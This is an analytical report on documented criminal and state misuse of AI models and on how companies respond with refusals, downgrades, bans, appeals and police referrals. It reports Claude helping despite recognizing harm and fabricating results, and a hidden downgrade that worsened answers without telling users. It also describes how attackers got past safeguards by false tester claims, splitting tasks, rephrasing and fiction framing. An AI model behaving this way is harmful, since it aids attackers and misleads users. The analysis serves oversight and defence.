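A larger problem is that the 67.3% describes only accounts that Anthropic caught and understood, so it can't be applied to everyone who misuses AI for hacking. In an invented example, 100 people use a model to write malware over several weeks, and 900 misuse it for a few hacking questions and leave. The long projects are easier to notice and describe, so the company catches and documents 60 of the 100 but only 45 of the 900. Malware writers then make up 57% of its sample, though they are 10% of the abusers. The real bias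 could be smaller or larger than in this example.

The same caution applies to the study's finding that the share of actors with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also report that actors increasingly asked for help with work inside networks, which suggests a real change, but a company that gets better at spotting such work will find more of it even if attackers don't change.

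Low figures can mislead too, because an attacker may switch from Claude to another company's model, or to ordinary hacking tools, once inside a victim's network. The 6.5% therefore measures only how often Anthropic observed Claude helping with lateral movement, and these attackers may have moved laterally more often than that.

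## What the reported cases show

### Hacking

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software by itself, to steal data and extort money. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

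The criminal listed their preferred methods in a file that Claude Code consulted throughout the work. The file also falsely described the user as an authorized security tester. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them and picked out the valuable data. It then read the victims' financial records to judge how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic writes in its summary that some demands were higher. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

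The company banned the accounts, started building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. The ransom note printed in the report is a simulation, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that a reader can check.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It told Claude that it was a security firm running a defensive test, and it used purpose-built software to divide the attack into small tasks that looked routine. That software later set the campaign apart in the study of banned accounts.

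Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a weakness, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Over ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

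The 2026 cases involve more damage. One Russian-speaking espionage operation, GTG-20006, targeted Ukrainian and European governments, embassies and drone makers. Anthropic says the evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. AI agents ran much of the phishing, sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection again. People chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

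The group stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and email from at least eight organizations. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognize a piece of malware, but Anthropic thinks AI can now remove that advantage, "at least in theory".

Other cases involved criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They collected passwords and access keys that companies had left exposed, then used AI agents to explore the systems they could now enter. In one attack, they used a single stolen key to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software supplier and reached the data of roughly 200 of its customers. They also stole victims' keys for AI services and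 used one for about three weeks to attack others at the victim's expense. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims and the authorities.

These reports include more targets than confirmed victims. The table adds two operations from 2026, one by a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media, and one by a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates.

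| Operation | Organizations targeted | What Anthropic confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 "potentially" affected | Thefts from several, with no total |
| Chinese state-linked campaign, 2025 | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | More than 20 | Mail stolen from at least 8 |
| Lone activist, 2026 | 42 | Access to at least 14 |
| Group with two undergraduates, 2026 | About 50 | Three thefts or break-ins described |

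News reports can blur this difference. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organizations, but Anthropic's count includes organizations that may appear only in the group's plans.

### The missing evidence in the November 2025 report

Security researchers criticized Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign because they could check little of it. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant, "Kostas T", who complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". An indicator of compromise is a trace of an attack, such as a server address or a file's hash, that defenders can look for in their own logs. Without these indicators, a company can't tell whether the same group has attacked it, and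 outside researchers can't connect the campaign to others they know about.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism that Claude did 80-90% of the work, and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports disagreement about how autonomous the attack was.

Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the work is hard to judge because the company doesn't define a unit of work. It bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. The AI's share would be very large if measured by requests, since software can send several per second, but much smaller if measured by important decisions.

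The attribution to China is also hard to check. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence for it. There can be good reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting victims or detection methods. SC Media, which was more sympathetic than most critics, found the technical details useful for planning defences and pointed out that victims and governments may need time to finish their own inquiries. But it noted that major disclosures usually come with indicators, confirmation from a third party or a government statement.

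Anthropic's September 2026 report is better in this respect, though not necessarily because of the criticism. It includes indicators for many of the new cases, such as the names of the Russian group's malware and server addresses used by the ShinyHunters suspects. It also refers to a separate July 2026 account by Microsoft of how attackers had reached hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi, a method the Russian group used. But its chapter on hacking adds no indicators for the November 2025 campaign, which it presents mainly as a model that others have since copied.

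Indicators would settle only part of the dispute. They can help confirm that an attack took place and identify the servers it came from, but the evidence of how much Claude did is in Anthropic's logs.

### Fraud

In February 2026, OpenAI described a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis. Its operators, very likely based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements and targeted them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist.

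The conversation then moved to the messaging service Telegram, where the men received both automated replies and messages from human workers. The workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks", such as a hotel deposit or support for a woman in a competition. They called the last and largest payment the "kill". ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and it produced daily reports on each target. One worker who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

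OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and a customer that used its models through the API. OpenAI thinks the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but the scammers' messages suggest only that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, and not every target pays. OpenAI also gets at least one sum wrong, converting a demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000 when it was worth about $1,200 at the time.

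AI may not have been the main reason people responded. OpenAI says the targeted advertisements appear to have been a key driver of engagement, and scammers could buy those before chatbots existed. The bans also did not end such scams in Cambodia. OpenAI acted again that summer against the network posing as romantic partners, investment experts and police officers. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* places what appears to be the same network in Poipet and adds that OpenAI blocked new registrations.

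Claude had a larger part in a fraud that Anthropic found in April 2026. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human, though about three in four profiles were AI. In two weeks, over 4,700 AI profiles sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real people, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio charged users to keep chatting and hired people for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls.

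The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion and didn't reveal how the studio made money. This only partly explains the failure, because in a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, and still stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio used, as well as Apple and Google. Anthropic gives no estimate of what users lost.

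### Surveillance

A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built a national surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the subscriber designed the system to get around that requirement.

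Claude did most of the software engineering, and the consultant decided what the system should do. The intelligence service runs the system on its own premises with AI models that don't depend on Anthropic, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance.

Anthropic contradicts itself about what else Claude did. Its overview says Claude designed the software but did not analyse the dossiers, while the case study says the consultant directed Claude to generate the dossiers. If the case study is right, Claude may have helped monitor particular people. The overview seems more plausible because the finished system uses local models.

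The effect on Malians is unknown. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists, but Anthropic doesn't link any of these cases to Lakana 360. The Next Web reports that Klein told Axios AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

In several surveillance cases, Claude refused an explicit request and then helped with a less obvious version of it. It refused explicit profiling requests from two Iranian security units but built many of the tools they used for profiling. In a case from China, it refused to prepare a report on possible unrest. After the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control.

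### Weapons

Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 kilometres, and another set of missiles. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers, running several copies at once. One wrote guidance and control software, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Its members assigned the tasks, supplied the hardware and carried out the field test.

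The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. At some point the group fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon.

The failed test is weak evidence of how much Claude helped. A rocket can fail because of its motor or airframe even if the software is good, and Anthropic had only a limited view of the programme. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group and shared information with governments and companies. By then, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude.

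In all four of the weapons-development cases that Anthropic describes, the people already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. In one case, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, and got as far as testing it in simulations and on real circuit boards. These cases are therefore evidence that Claude can replace programmers on a weapons project, but they don't show that it can enable a beginner to make weapons. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

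### Biology

The five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. The application for work on chikungunya came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The proposed research would have made the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. This work could help scientists design a vaccine, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

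Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, and in May 2026 the company banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days and then arranged for another company's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which gave less help. These models assisted with study design and data analysis, and Anthropic judges that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical.

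A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Across the five cases, Anthropic mostly saw plans, applications, computer models and reports, and none of the cases included a finished weapon or a known victim.

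Anthropic says it tightened its safeguards mainly because its models had improved. Tests of models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, showed that they could not meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research, so filters aimed at novices seemed enough. Anthropic can no longer rule out such help from current models because the evidence is uncertain, so it released Claude Fable 5 with the broad biology filters that Mowshowitz criticized.

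Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that researchers tied to hostile states routinely get around its access rules, often knowing that their work could be misused, but not as proof that Claude is about to cause a biological attack. The cases support Anthropic's proposals to check who users are and keep enough data to spot misuse. They support broad filters less strongly, since a persistent user can take a refused question to another company. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect scientists who may be innocent, so outside biologists can't judge how worrying the research was.

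### New abilities or faster work

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the threat actors it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods, and that it had found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive abilities. Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. CyberScoop went further and reported that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

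The two companies disagree less than this suggests, because OpenAI was writing mainly about what attackers can do, while Anthropic was writing mainly about who can do it and at what cost. Anthropic largely agrees with OpenAI about techniques. Its 2026 report calls the attacks it covers "familiar" and says that none depended on an entirely new technique. The Next Web summed up the findings as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which also fits what Verizon concluded from Anthropic's data on banned accounts.

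AI has let some people do familiar kinds of work, such as translation and programming, that they apparently couldn't have done alone. The operator who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria knew no Arabic and used Claude to write the messages in Syrian dialect. In August 2025, Anthropic described North Korean workers who had obtained programming jobs under false identities and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without AI.

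The evidence that AI replaces skill in hacking is weaker. One operation found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. CyberScoop describes it as the work of "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic describes a larger group in which two members were students. One of the two had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The case is good evidence that AI saves skilled people a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show what an unskilled person could do.

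Anthropic's cases do not fully support its claim that state and non-state attackers now have access to the same advanced capabilities. States use AI too, so they may keep their lead even as all attackers improve. The lone activist got into a third of the organizations on the target list, but these were political parties, media and their suppliers, which are probably easier to break into than a defence ministry.

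#### Dates, models and the choice of cases

Models improved a good deal between the two reports, which could explain part of the difference. But the companies were already describing autumn 2025 differently. Anthropic had described the extortion campaign two months before OpenAI's report and had detected the Chinese campaign a few weeks before it. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy new kinds of AI-enabled malware.

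The companies' products explain more of the difference between their cases. OpenAI's three hacking cases involved ChatGPT accounts whose users asked for pieces of code or help with phishing emails. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the attackers asked for harmless-looking parts and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says nobody used its models to run the attack tools in the case of a Russian-speaking malware developer. Claude Code can run commands itself, so Anthropic could watch a model take part in an attack. Anthropic's most powerful models don't explain the difference, since none of the hacking cases in its 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos.

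The companies also choose different cases. Anthropic picks the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers scams, influence operations and attempted social engineering. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, both cover influence operations. These reports don't show whether attackers also used OpenAI's models to run break-ins in 2026. OpenAI's statement of October 2025 is best read as describing what it had found on its own service at that time.

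#### Google's view

Google's threat intelligence group has a wider view than either company because it tracks misuse of Google's own Gemini models and also draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Those investigations include attacks that used other companies' AI. The group sounded more alarmed in its reports as 2026 went on. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

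In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed someone developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals planned to use this one on a large scale, but Google found it first and alerted the maker, which may have prevented the attack. Google was highly confident that AI was involved because the code read like a textbook and included an invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used Gemini.

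This case is one of the better candidates for AI giving attackers a new ability, because finding an unknown flaw takes more than copying a known method. But human experts have long found such flaws, and attackers could exploit this one only if they already had a valid password. The same report says that attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do, and that AI had brought no breakthrough in influence operations.

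By autumn Google's account was much more like Anthropic's. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covered Google's September report, whose title describes a move "from prompting to autonomy". In November Google wrote that attackers were increasingly using groups of autonomous AI agents. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

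Google also has a commercial interest in these attacks, since its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the November report, promotes a Google product as a defence against them. Even so, the change within one company's series of reports suggests that attackers' behaviour changed during 2026, and that the OpenAI and Anthropic reports disagree partly because of their dates.

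Attacks in which an AI system acts with more autonomy aren't necessarily more harmful. Anthropic says that people still choose the targets and decide how to profit from an attack. It also says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report.

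## Blocking users, hearing appeals and telling the police

A company that finds misuse can respond with anything from refusing a single request to giving the user's name to the police. Software can take the mildest steps automatically, because a mistake does little harm to an innocent user. The strongest steps need better evidence and a person's judgement. Companies often combine several responses, as OpenAI did when it banned the Cambodian scammers and shared what it knew with other companies and the authorities.

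### Refusals and weaker models

Refusing is appropriate when a request is harmful no matter who makes it, such as a request for a forged passport. But the account stays open, so the user can reword the request or split it into harmless-looking parts. The user can also take it to another chatbot. The smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT had refused to help plan it.

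A company can also pass the request to a weaker model, which makes sense when most people asking about a subject have good reasons. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers currently check every request to a Fable model. Opus 4.8 answers requests flagged for offensive hacking, and Opus 5 answers those flagged for biology or for building advanced AI models. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

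This method can be too strict. In June 2026 a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

Sending flagged questions to a weaker model can also be too lenient, because the weaker model may still be capable enough to help. Opus 5, which now receives the flagged biology questions, drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application, and its own filters did not block this.

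### Anthropic's hidden downgrade

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users could see when a question about hacking or biology had gone to a weaker model. A third safeguard, for people using Claude to develop advanced AI models, was hidden. Anthropic's terms restrict this work if the models would compete with its own. Fable still answered these users, but Anthropic deliberately worsened the answers, for example by altering the prompt. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a document about the model's safety, that this would "not be visible to the user", according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

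AI researchers objected that they could no longer tell a poor answer from a sabotaged one, and Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement to developers, which promised that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8: "You will see this every time it happens." Software that uses Claude through the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

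Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one until they find wording that gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

The argument about probing is good, and it applies to any notice a company sends to an abuser. But secrecy does more damage here than in most cases, because an honest user may rely on a bad answer without knowing that a better one existed. Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing, which is to charge for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, including those flagged as biology. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, but unfortunately biologists whom the classifier flags by mistake also have to pay.

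### Warnings, suspensions and bans

A warning is useful to users who may not know the rules, but it mainly tells a deliberate abuser that the company has noticed something. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a notice that gives users a chance to change their behaviour. For customers who build on its API, Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, so the customer has to work out which of its users caused the problem.

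A suspension suits cases in which the account's owner may be a victim. OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account that somebody else seems to have taken over, and Anthropic can put a whole organization on hold because of unusual activity. Such a hold stops a thief with a stolen access key, but it also locks out innocent employees. Suspensions can also be mistakes. On 5 June 2026 a fault at OpenAI caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended", according to the status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026).

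Companies ban users for serious or repeated violations. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service as grounds for a ban, and OpenAI may close an account if its owner fails to complete a required identity check. A banned user can still open another account. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application returned within days of Anthropic's ban.

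Companies can also ban the wrong people when they rely on a crude sign of wrongdoing. In October 2026 several Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport for an identity check. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy restricts countries and regions and doesn't mention citizenship. Anthropic had not commented, and the claims come from the users, so the passport may not have been the reason.

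### Appeals

Both companies let users contest a ban, but the procedures differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing a ban | A link in the notification email, or a web form | A form that opens only after logging in with the banned account |
| Contesting a warning | The same link or form | An email to the company |
| Recovering data | A request through the Privacy Portal | An export from the screen with the appeal form, sometimes restricted |
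| Reasons for the decision | OpenAI "may" give details and reasons | The appeals page doesn't promise any |

When a user appeals a ban, Anthropic's Safeguards team, which also enforces the rules, reviews the case again. OpenAI asks users for their account details and any relevant context, and restores access if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists roughly one overturned ban for every ten appeals in the first half of 2026.

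Many blocked users complain that nobody tells them what they did. In the Meduza story, a user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic wrote, without naming a rule, that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed them. In *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a user posted an equally vague email from OpenAI, which mentioned only "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies".

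A vague accusation is hard to answer. In *Account Deactivated* on OpenAI's forum, rvarella described receiving a ban email on 5 June, apparently the day of the faulty suspensions, and then an automated rejection of the appeal. Support staff acknowledged that a fault had closed some accounts by mistake and suggested appealing again. They later wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the ban stood and that they could give no further information. The ban may well have been correct, even if it came on the same day as the mistaken ones. But rvarella had no way to show otherwise, and asked how anyone could disprove an accusation they didn't understand.

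Companies have a reason to be vague about why they block someone, because a scammer who learns which prompts gave them away will write different ones next time. But a company can name the rule without revealing how it detected the violation. If Anthropic had told the man in New Zealand that it suspected him of using Claude from Russia, he could have sent proof of his address, and someone who really was in Russia would have learned very little.

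### Sharing information with other companies

Because a banned user can switch to a competitor, companies also warn each other. OpenAI, for example, tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan influence operation. In the dating-app fraud, Anthropic alerted Apple and Google, which could act against the apps through their app stores.

Sharing tips between companies is most useful when one company sees the preparation and another sees the victims. It works badly if the recipient treats a tip as proof. Suppose one provider wrongly bans a security tester and gives the tester's email address to four others, which ban it automatically. The tester now has to appeal to five companies, four of which have no evidence of their own to review. A recipient should therefore treat a tip as a reason to look at the account, just as it would treat a flag from a classifier. Participants in Lantern, a programme through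 which technology companies exchange signs of child sexual exploitation, do this by checking a shared username or email address against their own evidence and rules before acting.

Privacy also limits what companies can share. They can usually share the address of a server used in an attack with many recipients without exposing anyone innocent, but a conversation may name victims or bystanders.

### Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit

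Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers, investigators and analysts, also brings civil cases against criminals and prepares evidence for the police.

In December 2024 Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The defendants had collected customers' credentials that were exposed online and used them to enter the company's Azure OpenAI Service. They then got around its safeguards and resold access, with instructions for producing harmful images, including intimate pictures of celebrities. Banning the accounts would mainly have hurt the customers whose credentials the group was using.

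The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the business. When the case became public in January 2025, members of the group began to argue about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft to blame others. In February Microsoft named four members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139. They lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members to the police in several countries.

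The lawsuit gave Microsoft control of the group's website and put pressure on people the company had not yet identified, which a ban could not have done. But the lawsuit could not send anyone to prison, and an American judgment is hard to enforce against someone in Iran. The case was also unusually clear, because using stolen credentials is illegal whatever the user then asks the model to do. A court would have had much less reason to act against the Moscow procurement manager over polite emails to suppliers.

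In the tech-support fraud case, callers in India posed as Microsoft support staff and persuaded people in Japan, most of them over 50, to pay for repairs their computers didn't need. The callers used generative AI to find likely victims, create fake warning messages and translate into Japanese. The Japan Cybercrime Control Center, which brings police and companies together, passed information about the fake warnings to Microsoft, whose investigators traced them to the people behind them. On 28 May 2025, India's Central Bureau of Investigation searched 19 places, arrested six people and closed two call centres.

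Microsoft was well placed to help because the criminals were impersonating it, so it could track the fake warnings and the victims' complaints without reading anyone's chatbot conversations. A model developer that saw only the requests for translation would have had much less evidence to give the police. An investigation on this scale also takes too long for most cases of misuse.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

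In both Microsoft cases, the company went to the authorities about crimes that had already happened. Deciding whether to report someone who may commit a crime is much harder.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for doing so.

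The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had debated whether to call the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes the province's lawsuit, which alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. No court has tested that allegation.

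On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Dozens of people were injured.

After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for recognizing returning banned users had missed. It then shared the second account with the police. A company that bans a user without referring them to the police can therefore end up knowing less about them than before, because it has closed the account its reviewers were worried about.

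#### The changed rule

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting after the press reported the ban. In a follow-up letter on 26 February, O'Leary described a more flexible referral rule. Reviewers no longer expect a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She wrote that under this rule, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

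The published wording has changed less than this suggests. In a 2025 blog post quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism, OpenAI wrote that it "may" go to the police over "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI states that it does notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk". Both versions require the danger to be imminent. The main difference is in what reviewers accept as evidence, which outsiders can't tell from the rule.

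O'Leary also wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", so some of it probably came before the shooting. She doesn't say whether anyone reviewed earlier bans. A company that lowers its threshold should at least recheck the cases it recently decided not to refer, because those are the most likely to include people the old rule missed.

OpenAI also promised Canada that it would set up a direct contact with Canadian police, send distressed users to local services, get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

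#### Lawsuits and legislation

Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI for negligence and for aiding the attack. There were 37 claims after a new group joined in September 2026, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation. The province also sued in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It is seeking money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

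The cases also concern what ChatGPT told her. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and that it helped her improve a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made. If that is accurate, OpenAI had chances to intervene besides referring her to the police.

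OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. It denies having the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI also argues that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers support OpenAI's claim that the safeguards often worked, but they also help the plaintiffs, because the company might have noticed a user whose requests ChatGPT had refused so many times.

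OpenAI also tried to keep her conversations secret, citing the police investigation and privacy laws. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a general sealing order and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. The text of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public four days later. By 8 December the court had not decided whether the company had a duty to warn. OpenAI has used the same defence in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

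The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June, which would, among other things, require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, wrote that it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one.

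### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold for reporting users to the police should catch more real plans, but it also leads a company to report more innocent people. In a hypothetical example, reviewers at a provider see 10,000 users a year who have written about violence, and ten of them would go on to attack someone.

| Rule for referral | Users reported | Would have attacked | Would not have attacked |
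|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing must all appear | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Reviewers may infer the danger from other signs | 1,000 | 7 | 993 |

The flexible rule leads to reports on four more attackers and 946 more innocent people, or nearly 240 for each additional attacker. The first few referrals are the easiest to justify, and each loosening of the rule adds weaker cases.

Something similar happened in Pennsylvania, which at the end of 2014 widened its definition of child abuse and the group of people who must report it. Reports rose from about 29,000 in 2014 to about 41,000 in 2015, and confirmed cases rose from about 3,300 to about 4,200. So the change did lead to more abuse being found, although some of the increase may come from the new definition. About one in nine reports led to a confirmed case in 2014, compared with about one in 13 of the additional reports in 2015. Plans for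 a mass shooting are far rarer than child abuse, so a much smaller share of a chatbot company's additional reports would probably be confirmed.

Reporting a threat to the police doesn't guarantee that anyone prevents the attack, either. The best-known duty to warn comes from a Californian case. In 1969 a psychologist told campus police that his patient, Prosenjit Poddar, intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Officers questioned him, found him rational and let him go, and about two months later he killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

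That duty is narrower than the one the plaintiffs need. It generally applies only when there is an identifiable victim, and OpenAI's account of its old rule suggests that Van Rootselaar may not have named one. A therapist has also met the patient, whereas a chatbot company may know only a user's email address and messages. But the company can reread all of those messages, and it already employs people to judge whether they are a threat.

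A mistaken report can seriously harm an innocent person. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the police investigated him. They cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022. A visit from armed officers can also endanger someone in a mental health crisis.

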